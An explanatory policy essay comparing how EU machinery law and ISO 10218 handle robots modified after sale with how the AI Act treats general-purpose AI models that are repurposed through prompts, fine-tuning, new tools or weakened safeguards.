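# Industrial robot safety rules as a model for certifying general-purpose AI that is repurposed after release

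## How a machine is declared safe, and how a robot or an AI model comes to be used for something else

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that factories use for welding, painting, packing and loading other machines. The manufacturer usually does not know which of these jobs the arm will do. A second firm fits a tool, writes a program and puts up a fence, and a few years later the factory may give the same arm a new tool and a new job. Similarly, a developer trains a general-purpose AI model to handle a very wide range of tasks, and other companies then turn it into a tutor, a coding assistant or a filter for job applications. Safety rules for machinery that changes after sale have developed over decades, while rules for AI have developed over only a few years. In both fields, when a product's use changes, someone has to decide whether the old safety assessment still covers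 it.

### How a maker assesses a machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires firms to assess a machine's risks before selling it in Europe. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. To assess the risks, the maker sets the limits of the machine, finds its hazards, estimates the risk that each one poses, decides whether that risk needs reducing, and reduces it if necessary. The maker then repeats these steps, because a protective measure can create a new hazard.

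For a product that may be put to a new use, the step that matters most is setting the limits. These include the intended use, which the regulation defines as use in accordance with the instructions, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, which departs from the instructions but follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as climbing onto a conveyor to free a stuck box. The maker's manual therefore determines much of what the assessment covers, and a use that is neither in the manual nor readily predictable falls outside it.

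Engineers usually follow ISO 12100, the basic machine safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010), in these steps. In a chapter on the standard, Kjellén and Albrechtsen explain that setting the limits helps engineers understand the machine and describe it well enough for the later steps. They say this description covers every phase of the machine's life and the people, other machines and surroundings it will encounter.

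For a robot that stacks cartons on a pallet, the limits are the weight of the cartons, the reach of the arm, the floor area, and the people who enter that area, namely an operator who removes full pallets and a technician who clears jams. One hazard is that the arm pins the technician against the pallet frame. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the risk estimate under ISO 12100 depends on how severe the harm would be, how many people it would injure, and how probable it is given their exposure. A crushed chest is severe and jams happen every day, so this risk needs reducing. The regulation requires the maker to try to design the hazard out, perhaps with a slower and lighter arm, before turning to protective measures such as a fence whose gate stops the robot when it opens. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last, for whatever risk is left.

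Safety measures can create new hazards. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's manual for its inspectors, describes one such case. A worker walked into the space around a running robot, and the arm pinned the worker against a post that the accident report called a "safety pole". The two possible causes were poor fencing and the position of the pole, which created a crushing hazard.

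Machines that learn are harder to fit into this scheme. Two European Union rules for these machines depend on someone having defined a task. The maker must consider any hazards it can foresee at the time of sale that will arise later as the machine's behaviour changes in intended ways. The control system must also keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space".

### Standards, declarations and certificates

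Machinery law sets goals and leaves most of the engineering to standards. In Europe, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), the technical detail comes mainly from harmonised standards written by European standards organisations. A maker who follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards come in three layers. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, set out principles for all machines. Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, such as emergency stops. Type-C standards deal with one kind of machine, as ISO 10218 does for robots.

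Under EU law, the makers of most machines confirm compliance themselves. The maker compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity that makes it legally responsible, puts the CE marking on the machine, and keeps the papers for at least ten years. This self-declaration differs from certification, in which an independent body examines something and issues a certificate. The law involves an independent body, called a notified body, only for products it lists. A notified body must take part for six categories, including vehicle lifts and machine-learning safety components whose behaviour evolves. It may examine a specimen of the design, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or inspect the individual machine. For nineteen other categories, such as circular saws and metal presses, the maker may assess alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

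Industrial robots as such are in neither group, so the firm that completes a robot installation can usually declare it safe on its own signature, even though some parts of the installation, such as devices that detect people, are among the nineteen. A CE marking alone does not show that anyone independent has looked at the machine. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears after the mark.

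One reason the European Commission may require a notified body for a category of machinery with a serious inherent risk is that the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. The same reasoning applies easily to general-purpose AI models, whose risks are hard to measure even for the people who train them.

### Why a robot's risk depends on its task

OSHA names four parts of a robot system: the arm, or manipulator; the controller, which runs the program; the teach pendant, a handheld device workers use to program the arm's movements; and the end-effector, which is the gripper, welding torch or other tool at the end of the arm. The integrator, the firm that combines everything into a working installation, adds conveyors, worktables, fences, gates that stop the robot when they open, and scanners that detect people. Software settings called safety functions can also cap the robot's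 speed, force or reach, and an inspector has to read them off a display. The inspector can quickly check whether anyone has altered these settings since the last inspection by comparing checksums, short codes that a computer calculates from the settings.

None of this makes it possible to judge the safety of the arm alone. OSHA notes that even a robot that can lift only three kilograms may be part of a very dangerous application. The arm might carry a blade, for example. Robots designed to touch people without hurting them can't be judged alone either. The combined force and pressure from the arm, the tool and the workpiece must stay below a limit that depends on the part of the body they hit. A sheet of cut metal presses on a hand differently from a smooth plastic housing.

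For this reason OSHA recommends a separate risk assessment for every installation, even when two in the same plant use identical equipment. The arms may differ in path or posture, or handle different parts, and one robot may stand beside a wall that could trap a worker while the other stands beside a walkway. A change in the part being handled can by itself alter how the robot moves. Changing the job also brings people close to the machine. Studies in Sweden and Japan cited in the manual indicated that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, adjustment and repair, rather than normal operation.

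### What a general-purpose model is, and five ways to repurpose it

A general-purpose model is a large neural network that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, distinguishes the model from an AI system, which is roughly the finished application, including the model, an interface, instructions and anything else needed to serve a user.

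The easiest way to repurpose a model is to write new instructions. Most applications put a standing text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types. A company can turn its customer service chatbot into a recruitment tool by replacing "answer questions about our products" with "rank these applicants" in that prompt. This takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights, but it can move the application into another legal class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam marking among the high-risk uses.

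Fine-tuning changes the released model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand legal letters. The aim is usually narrow, but the model's other behaviour may change too, because it depends on the same weights. No common robot modification is quite like this. A new program, for example, changes where the arm moves but not its motors or joints.

Giving an AI model new tools or data is closer to fitting a robot with a new gripper. A model that could only write text can now search the web, run code, send e-mail or make payments, or draw on a firm's customer records. Its mistakes can then lead to wrong payments as well as wrong text.

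A company can also replace the model underlying its product while keeping the product's name, instructions and tools, much as a factory might install a new robot arm in an old cell and keep the old program and fence. Sometimes the company does this to save money, and sometimes it has to because its supplier retires the old version. Instructions that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one.

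The last way is to alter the safeguards, as when someone on a factory floor raises a robot's speed limit or takes down its fence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists safeguards for AI in a passage on its new ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filters on requests and outputs, usage restrictions, and systems that detect abuse. Refusal training is built into the model's weights, while filters run separately. A supplier that hosts the model can therefore keep its filters in place whatever its customers do, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filters out and try to train the refusals away. Under the same passage, a provider must allow for foreseeable circumvention of its safeguards "without significant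 technical modification", so it does not seem to have to account for heavier tampering.

In practice, these changes often happen together. A hospital that builds an assistant to sort patients by urgency may write new instructions, fine-tune the model on old cases and connect it to patient records in the same month. Under a rule that assesses each change separately, all of them could count as minor, even if their combined effect is large.

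### What "certifying" AI can mean today

An AI company can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the company's AI management system rather than its models. That system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which the company governs its work on AI. DQS, a firm that sells this certification, describes an independent two-stage audit, followed by a certificate and periodic surveillance. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the auditors and classes their work as third-party conformity assessment. A certified developer can still release a model that becomes dangerous after someone else spends an afternoon fine-tuning it, and the certificate would remain valid.

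The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of a high-risk AI system itself before it goes on the market. The EU has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A main reason for the delay was the lack of standards. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

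Outside bodies will play a modest part. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition can currently require an outside assessment. A CV-sorting tool will reach the market on its provider's own declaration, as most machines do. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems that a model developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Unusually, the Commission itself will be responsible for any outside assessment these systems need, though the assessment will still be of the system for its particular purpose.

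As of December 2026, the AI Act had no conformity assessment for general-purpose models themselves. Their providers have duties under a separate chapter of the Act, which the AI Office enforces. The amendments of July 2026 changed conformity assessment in several ways, but the explanation that precedes them applies it only to AI systems, not to models. Providers can follow a code of practice, which the European Union describes as having limited legal effect and giving no presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards could give that presumption, but European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not yet requested any for these models by October 2026.

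Machinery law is strongest in providing a baseline for judging later changes, and general-purpose AI has a much weaker one. A machine comes with an original assessment for a stated use, and anybody can compare a later change against it. The only baseline for a general-purpose model is whatever tests its developer ran and chose to publish, and the model's stated use may be little more than a list of things that customers must not do with it.

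### Four questions for any rule about change

Whatever the product, a rule about changes after sale has to answer the same four questions.

1. What counts as a change that matters? The answer is the reassessment trigger, the rule that separates changes that require a new safety assessment from those that do not. It may refer to the intended purpose, to the size of the change, to new hazards, or to a list that the maker drew up in advance.
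2. Who must reassess? It could be the original maker, the firm that made the change, or the organisation that uses the product. In EU machinery law, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" in the course of business takes on the maker's duties.
3. What must they reassess? They may have to start again with the whole product or look only at the part that the change affects. Either way they need enough information about the original to do it.
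4. Who checks? Sometimes nobody does until after an accident. Otherwise it may be the modifier itself, a customer, a notified body or a public authority, and it makes a difference whether they look before the changed product goes into use or afterwards.

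## A robot arm sold without a task: how ISO 10218 divides the work of assessment

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. It has two parts because the firm that makes an arm knows how strong it is and how quickly it stops, while the integrator that installs it knows what it will carry and who will work near it. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the arm alone and treats it as partly completed machinery, the EU legal term for an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself. Part 2 covers the arm once someone has given it a tool, a program and a job. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the British edition of Part 2.

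### Which hazards belong to the arm and which to the job

Each part has an annex that matches its clauses to the safety requirements of EU machinery law, and comparing the annexes shows how the two parts divide these requirements. Both annexes cover mechanical strength, stability and the emergency stop. Only the Part 2 annex covers objects that fall or fly out of the machine and people who get trapped inside it, because a bare arm holds nothing it could drop and has no fence that could trap anyone. For the same reason, Part 1 leaves the hazards of welding, laser cutting and machining to whoever designs the application.

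Part 1 covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, while Part 2 covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. The manufacturer is not expected to foresee every job a factory might find for the arm. Even for integrators, the introduction to Part 2 does not list every hazard, because there are too many kinds of application and because two applications of the same kind can carry different risks, such as one robot handling a small hot metal bolt and another handling a large box of paper tissues.

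Part 2 defines what the integrator must assess in three layers. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, describes the first two in its article *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). A robot system is the arm, its end-effector, and any sensors and equipment that the end-effector needs. A robot application adds the workpieces, the task program, and the machinery that supports the task. Nelson Shea describes the last layer in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). A robot cell is an application with safeguards that protect people, which may be light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence. Nelson Shea led the group that revised the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

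A collaborative application contains at least one collaborative task, meaning a part of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and a worker are inside the same safeguarded space. The 2025 edition does not use the term "collaborative robot". According to the introductions to both parts, "only the application can be developed, verified and validated" as collaborative. John Jakomin, chief engineer of the robotics company Slip Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that the change was an "overdue correction", because collaboration depends on how a factory uses the robot.

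### What changed from the 2011 edition

Part 2 focused on the robot system in its 2011 edition and on the application in its 2025 edition. Nelson Shea says the older text already implied that integrators should consider the parts, the intended use and the safeguards, but only careful readers would have noticed. The 2025 edition explicitly includes the workpiece and the program in what the integrator assesses. A factory that loads a new program on the same arm and gripper has therefore changed the assessed application.

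The revision also changed how reliable the safety functions must be. Engineers grade this with performance levels from a, the lowest, to e. At level d, the chance that a function fails dangerously is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the 2011 edition required level d for all safety-related control functions, along with a design in which a single fault does not disable the function. The new Part 2 lists almost every safety function that a robot application could have and gives each one a default level. The emergency stop needs only level c, while level d applies to the protective stop, which a gate or scanner triggers, and to the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. A designer may depart from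 a default after a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork.

Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and their controls usually need only level b. Part 1 includes a test of the maximum force these robots can exert. All other industrial robots, which IBF Solutions expects to be the vast majority, are in Class II. By Nelson Shea's count, Part 1 now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few.

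The rest of the revision mostly combines guidance from separate documents. It incorporates the 2016 specification on people and robots sharing a space, including its limits on force and pressure, and adds cybersecurity requirements. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) notes that the revision also incorporates earlier guidance on grippers and on stations where workers load parts by hand.

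Both parts now have legal weight in Europe, though perhaps briefly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed them as harmonised standards from 7 September 2026, which gives firms that follow them a presumption of conformity with the old Machinery Directive. The same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation takes over. Unless the Commission lists the standards again under the regulation, the presumption will last less than five months.

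### The papers that go with the robot

The maker of a bare arm signs a declaration of incorporation instead of a declaration of conformity. In it, the maker lists the legal safety requirements the arm already meets and states that nobody may put the arm into service until the finished machine complies. Under the declaration Universal Robots (2025) issues for its UR15, UR20 and UR30 arms, the integrator is responsible for the completed machine, the CE marking and the declaration of conformity. On its support pages, the company describes its robots as meeting three EU directives "to the extent possible for an incomplete machine".

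The maker also has to supply assembly instructions, which set out the conditions for building the arm into a machine safely. Under Part 1, the handbook covers the arm's intended use, installation, stopping, programming, safety functions and cybersecurity, among other things. Part 1 also prescribes how the maker measures stopping time and distance, because the integrator needs those figures to decide how far away to put a gate. The Universal Robots manual requires a risk assessment of the application and disclaims all liability if someone damages or modifies the robot.

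The integrator then assesses the whole cell, checks that the safeguards and settings work, and signs the declaration of conformity for the finished machine. If the integrator has followed the arm maker's instructions, it doesn't need to recalculate the strength of the joints, but it needs to know whether its gripper and load are within the rated payload and whether its speed limit is the one the fence was designed for.

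The factory receives the "information for use", which matters most for later changes. Nelson Shea tells users to expect a handbook that covers the whole cell, its intended use, the limits of its range of motion, installation, first set-up and recommended training. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), an interview with an engineer at a German maker of safety sensors, adds the checks and inspection intervals that the factory needs. EU-OSHA says that if people share the space with the robot, the handbook must also describe the type of collaboration, the system's limitations and the skills that operators need. A factory that has lost the handbook, or received one with too little detail, has no proper baseline for judging a new job.

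### When the user becomes the integrator

Many factories buy an arm, a gripper and a fence and put the cell together themselves. Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, though Nelson Shea warns that these factories may think they are exempt. They have to carry out the risk assessment, choose and test the safeguards, and write the user manual for their own staff.

The same reasoning covers later changes. A technician who writes a new program or fits a new gripper is doing integration work, so the factory should set the new limits, reassess whatever the change affects, test the altered safety settings and correct the handbook. If the factory hires an outside integrator, that firm takes over these tasks, but the factory still has to tell it what the cell is for and who goes near it.

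The standard has less reach over users. Its introduction lists robot makers, integrators, and health and safety bodies as the groups it is relevant to, and users among the others it may affect. Markus Bechtel, an engineer at SICK, says it is directed only at makers and integrators, though Part 2 also specifies the information that users need. A 2020 draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST published as *Robotics* (2021), warned readers that any of its requirements might apply to them even where the text didn't assign them the task. The final introduction has only a milder remark that users can also take on any of the other roles.

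In practice, users often take on the integrator's role without noticing. A firm that sells robot cells knows it is an integrator and buys the standard, but a shift supervisor who raises the speed to catch up on late orders probably regards this as running the machine. Because the standard is voluntary, a factory's duty to act has to come from machinery law, which determines when a change makes the factory responsible as a manufacturer, and from workplace law, which in the United States draws on a national edition of the standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06.

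### Four changes to one cell

Suppose an arm in a fenced cell stacks cartons on a pallet, moving at up to 1.2 metres per second. When someone opens the gate, the switch and controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to brake, so it stops after 0.4 seconds. The gate is 0.8 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach. These figures are invented, but the calculations below follow the usual method in machine safety, which assumes that a person walks towards the hazard at 1.6 metres per second.

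First, the factory moves the pallet to the other side of the cell and teaches the arm a new path. Someone must then look for new places where the arm could pin a person against the fence or a post. They must also check its stopping distance in the new posture, since an outstretched arm takes longer to stop. The teaching also needs assessing, because a technician may stand inside the fence while the robot is under power, protected by the reduced speed limit and a switch that must be held for the arm to move.

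How much work a change takes depends on what the integrator originally assessed. If the integrator assessed the whole restricted space, which is the region that mechanical stops or software limits allow the arm to enter, a new path inside it needs little more than a check for new pinch points. If the integrator assessed only the original path, the factory has to start the layout again. Assessing the whole space takes more work at first but makes later changes easier.

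Next, the factory replaces the carton gripper with a magnetic one and starts stacking sharp sheet metal. The arm maker's assessment still holds if the gripper and sheet together are within the rated payload, but the integrator's assessment of the tool and workpiece no longer does. The technician must enter new values for the payload and the tool centre point, which is the reference point the controller uses to calculate the tool's position and speed. With the old values, the software would monitor the speed of the wrong point.

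A dropped carton lands on the floor, but a sheet that slips from a moving gripper can fly like a blade, so the fence has to be strong and high enough to catch it. A long sheet also sticks out beyond the gripper and may reach places the bare arm could not. The assessor has to consider what happens if the power fails while the magnet is holding a sheet. Workers who load sheets by hand and technicians who clear jams can now cut themselves even when the robot is still.

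The third change, and the least visible, is that the factory raises the arm's top speed to 2 metres per second. The arm now needs 0.5 seconds to brake, so the total stopping time rises from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The gate is 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. Before the change, a person walking through it would cover only 0.64 metres before the arm stopped. Now the person would cover 0.96 metres in the stopping time and come within reach while the arm is still moving, so the gate is too close even though nobody has moved it.

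Higher speed also requires a new assessment of whether the gripper can hold its load, how far a lost sheet would fly and how hard the arm would hit someone. The hazards of handling sheet by hand do not change. Someone has to change the speed-limiting function's setting and then test it, because Part 2 requires verification of safety settings as well as physical guards.

Finally, the factory replaces the fence with a scanner so that people can work in the same space as the robot. This makes it a collaborative application and reopens almost all of the assessment. The fence kept people out and also contained flying objects, such as a sheet of metal, which a scanner can't stop.

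If the scanner is to keep people and the moving robot apart, the method is speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, so the required distance is roughly

S = 1.6 × (t₁ + t₂) + v × t₁ + d

where t₁ is the reaction time, t₂ the braking time, v the robot's speed and d its braking distance. Designers add allowances for how far a person can reach before the scanner responds and for errors in measured positions. At 2 metres per second, with a braking distance of 0.5 metres, the sum is 0.96 + 0.2 + 0.5, or 1.66 metres before allowances. If the robot slows to 0.4 metres per second when someone approaches, and so brakes in 0.1 seconds over 2 centimetres, the distance falls to 0.38 metres. The required distance therefore depends on the speed the factory has just raised.

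If people will touch the robot, the designer must use power and force limiting, which keeps any contact below set limits on force and pressure. EU-OSHA restricts this method to specially designed robots without sharp edges, and according to IBF Solutions the pressure limits matter most for sharp contact points on tools and workpieces. Sheet metal probably rules the method out. The cell might pass if people touch the robot while it handles cartons, or if it handles sheet metal behind a fence, but fail if people touch it while it handles sheet metal. Someone who assessed the gripper while the fence was up, and later assessed removing the fence assuming the robot handled cartons, could approve both changes and miss the danger of combining them.

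The assessor also has to consider how the robot restarts after a stop, how it switches between working alone and working beside people, and what happens when several people enter at once. Bechtel thinks it rarely makes sense to remove all additional protective devices. His employer sells such devices, but the sheet-metal example supports his view.

### Does a general-purpose model work like a robot arm?

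An integrator can rely on the arm maker's assessment because the maker has documented the arm's limits, such as payload, reach, force and stopping distance, and its interfaces, such as the mounting plate, emergency-stop wiring and software settings. The assessment holds for any task as long as the integrator stays within those limits and uses the interfaces as described, so the maker of the arm in the cell did not have to consider sheet metal. A component can therefore be assessed without a task, as long as its maker documents for the next firm where the assessment stops applying.

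The AI Act has a similar arrangement. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. It must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
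- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the architecture and the number of parameters (the model's weights)
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- how the model interacts with outside software and hardware, and the technical means needed to integrate it
- information about the training data

Some of these entries work the same way as a robot's. The maximum input size is a hard limit, like reach, because no product can make the model take in a longer text at once. The formats and technical means describe interfaces, and if a company ignores them, its product will usually fail immediately.

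Nothing on the list corresponds to payload or force. An arm maker can give an upper limit on force because the motors and safety functions cap it. An AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it, which gives only a lower limit. A model that fails to write working attack code in a test may still write it when given a better prompt, a new tool or further training. The company building on the model needs the upper limit, because the safety of its product depends on the worst the model might do.

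An arm's documents do not limit harm either, since a weak arm can hold a blade. The integrator can still work out the danger by combining the arm's speed and force with the sharpness of the tool. But a hospital that wants a model to sort patients by urgency can't calculate from a parameter count and a list of intended tasks how often the model will misjudge a heart attack. It has to test the finished system on cases like the ones it treats.

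Companies can still use part of the robot approach by putting the limit at the interface. If a model can make payments only through a tool that refuses to spend more than €50 a day, its payment errors cost at most €50 a day. This is much like a speed limit in a robot's controller, which works whatever program the arm is running. But it helps only with harm that passes through an interface the company can restrict. A medical chatbot has to be able to give advice, and bad advice goes through the same channel as good advice.

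The comparison with partly completed machinery also has a more basic flaw. A bare arm can't do a job until a firm integrates it, and that firm assesses the finished machine. A model behind a plain chat window can already do thousands of jobs, and a member of the public can give it another in a sentence. The AI Act has no general counterpart to the declaration of incorporation, because its conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems.

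ISO's decision to stop calling arms collaborative applies better to AI. A developer can't establish that a model is safe for schoolchildren, because that depends on the tutoring product, its instructions and filters, and the pupils' ages. But a model that can help someone break into computer networks has that ability before anyone builds a product on it, so assessors who looked only at applications would miss it.

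Article 53 leaves two further gaps that robot integrators don't face to the same degree. The provider must give the authorities its record of testing and results if they ask, but test results aren't among the minimum contents of the documentation for companies building on the model. If an arm maker gave its stopping distances only to the authorities, the integrator wouldn't know where to place a gate. Article 53 also exempts the models that outsiders can alter most freely from the documentation duty. A model under a free and open-source licence is exempt if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the Act classes it as posing systemic risk.

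The annex also doesn't require the provider to say which later changes would make its tests out of date. Under Part 1 of ISO 10218, the robot maker's handbook has a section on changing or adding component parts.

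## The EU Machinery Regulation's test for a modified machine

Under EU machinery law, a factory that alters a robot cell can become legally responsible for it as a manufacturer. The 2006 Machinery Directive does not define how significant a change must be for this to happen. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, trade bodies, machine makers, integrators and safety experts in the member states had to judge for themselves which changes required a new assessment and a new CE marking.

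The European Union filled this gap in Article 3(16) of the new Machinery Regulation. A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
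4. It requires either guards or protective devices "the processing of which necessitates the modification of the existing safety control system", or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

### What the conditions leave out

Software counts as much as hardware. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen (2024) treat any new or changed program as a digital modification in *Transformation of machinery*, a guideline from the Dutch technology industry federation FME. They also consider an owner who takes a production line apart, moves it to another EU country and rebuilds it exactly as before. The move is neither a physical nor a digital modification, and it is not a substantial one, though they want the owner to test every safety-critical point as if the line were new. By the same logic, a factory that feeds a different material into an unaltered machine has not modified it.

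The definition of substantial modification covers finished machinery and certain related products, but not partly completed machinery. A bare robot arm is partly completed machinery, so no change to it counts as a substantial modification. This does little harm, because the integrator has to assess the finished cell anyway.

Whether the manufacturer foresaw a change depends on who the manufacturer is. For a finished cell, it is the integrator that signed the declaration of conformity, so an arm maker's general remark that customers may fit other grippers probably doesn't cover a new gripper in that cell. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen give the example of a sorting conveyor whose maker designed it to run at 2.5 metres per second but set it to 1.5 because the customer did not yet need the capacity. Raising the speed later takes an extra motor, but they don't count the change as substantial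 because the maker had designed all the safety measures for the higher speed. On this reading, a maker foresees a change by preparing for it, so an integrator could charge more for a cell with several jobs already assessed and spare the factory some reassessments later.

Someone has to do a risk assessment to find out whether a change creates a new hazard or raises a risk, so the factory must do much of the work before it knows whether the law requires the rest.

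The last condition is the hardest to interpret. It resembles the test in *Interpretationspapier zum Thema "Wesentliche Veränderung von Maschinen"* (2015), guidance on the old directive that the German labour ministry (BMAS) drew up with state authorities, accident insurers and industry associations. There, the assessor first checks whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. If they are, the change is not substantial, even if it has raised a risk. If they aren't, the assessor considers whether a simple protective device would make the machine safe again. A fixed fence counts as simple. So does an interlocked gate or a light curtain if the existing safety controller can already process its signal, or if the device only stops the dangerous movement and does so independently of that controller. The change is substantial only when simple devices are not enough.

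Suppose a change creates a place where the machine could crush a hand. If nobody needs to reach in there, the factory bolts on a cover and the change is not substantial. If an operator has to reach in every few minutes, the factory needs a door that stops the machine, and if the old controller cannot handle that door's signal, the change is substantial even though the hazard is the same. The test therefore depends on whether the existing safeguards still suffice and, if they don't, on how extensively the fix alters the machine, rather than on how dangerous the change is.

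Some hazards need other remedies. A welding job may need fume extraction, and heavier parts may need a hoist. Neither remedy is clearly a guard or a protective device, and neither makes the machine more stable or stronger, so on a literal reading a change that requires only these remedies falls outside the definition.

A new purpose is not one of the test's conditions either. BMAS lists a change of intended use, including a change in the materials a machine processes, among the reasons to examine a machine, but the outcome still depends on the hazards and safeguards. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification does include a change of intended purpose. If a chatbot's owner turned it into a recruitment tool by rewriting the system prompt, the rewrite would be a digital change under the machinery test, but the new purpose would matter only if it called for something like new guards.

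### What the modifier takes on

Under Article 18, anyone who carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer. That person must ensure and declare, "on its sole responsibility", that the machine meets the current requirements, and must produce the technical file, the instructions, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen describe the old machine as little more than a donor of parts. In one of their examples, a gardening business fits a lawn mower with a bigger engine from another mower and so takes on all the duties of a company that makes mowers for sale. A private person who did the same to a mower for personal use would be exempt.

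If several machines work together as an assembly and the modification affects the safety of only one, the modifier's duties cover only that machine, provided the risk assessment shows this. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen apply this to a fifteen-year-old production line whose maker has gone bankrupt. The owner replaces a manual workstation in the middle with a robot. The firm doing the work assesses the robot section and its connections to the adjacent sections, including access routes and the emergency stop system, but does not assess the rest of the line.

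There is no such relief for a single machine. Jens Müller, a robot safety consultant who sits on ISO committees, explains in item's *Machinery Regulation* that a substantial modification reopens the assessment of the entire machine, because its safety functions depend on one another. The assessor also has to apply the current state of the art, so an old machine may need a new control cabinet and redesigned guards. Müller says companies often discover that a supposedly small project costs more than a new machine. Whether a robot cell is one machine or an assembly of several can therefore make a large difference to the cost.

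The modifier may also lack the baseline assessment. The original maker has to keep the technical file for only ten years and doesn't have to give it to a customer. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen suggest buying the file under a confidentiality agreement, paying the original maker to do part of the work, or reconstructing the data by measurement and reverse engineering. A factory would have much more trouble reconstructing why the original engineers ruled out a particular hazard than measuring the strength of a steel frame.

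Article 17 sets a lower threshold for importers and distributors. They take on the manufacturer's duties if they sell a product under their own name, or if they modify it so that compliance "might be affected", even if the change creates no new hazard and requires no new guard. Article 17 also covers partly completed machinery, so a dealer who changes the software of a bare robot arm before reselling it can become its manufacturer. A factory that makes the same change to an arm in a working cell becomes a manufacturer only if the change meets all the conditions in Article 3(16).

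Modifiers follow the same conformity routes under Article 25 as original makers, so most of them, including a factory that modifies a robot cell, can assess the result without an outside body. New cybersecurity requirements could make this harder for machines in Part B of the regulation's list, such as metal presses, whose makers may assess alone only if they follow harmonised standards. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that Part B machines with digital elements may need a notified body where no suitable standard covers those elements. A factory that substantially modifies a press with digital elements in 2027 could therefore need outside approval solely because such a standard is missing.

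### The four changes to the example cell

In the example cell, an arm stacks cartons behind a fence. The factory moves the pallet and teaches the arm a new path, switches to a magnetic gripper to handle sheet metal, raises the arm's speed, and finally replaces the fence with a scanner.

The new path is a digital change and very probably not a substantial modification. If the integrator's handbook allows any path inside the restricted space, the integrator foresaw the change, so it is not a substantial modification. If the handbook does not, the new path might create a hazard by letting the arm pin a technician against a post. The factory can remove that hazard by moving the pallet, fitting a fixed barrier or tightening the software limits on the arm's movement. Tightening the limits alters the safety control system, which leaves some doubt. But the regulation's test is about alterations that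 a new guard or device makes necessary, and a tighter limit is not a guard or device.

The change to sheet metal is much harder to judge. The integrator assessed cartons, so it probably did not foresee the change, and sharp sheets that can fly out of the gripper or cut a hand are new hazards. A higher, stronger fence deals with flying sheets without sending a signal to the controller. A power failure while the magnet is holding a sheet is harder to deal with. If the factory buys a gripper whose magnets hold without power, it needs no new protective device, and the change is probably not substantial. If it buys an ordinary electromagnet with a sensor that stops the arm when the grip weakens, the controller has to process a new safety signal, and the change may well be substantial. The rule therefore favors the better design, since the factory avoids a new declaration by removing the hazard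 at its source.

The other half of the last condition covers extra measures for the strength of the machine. The more natural reading is that it concerns the load-bearing structure, for example an arm that needs a stronger base. But if the fence needs heavier posts and deeper anchors, someone could argue that these count too, since the fence is part of the cell.

The gripper may itself be a regulated product. The regulation covers interchangeable equipment, meaning a device that an operator attaches to a machine to give it a new function, but excludes tools, which it does not define. If a magnetic gripper is interchangeable equipment, it needs its own declaration of conformity, whether or not the factory has substantially modified the cell.

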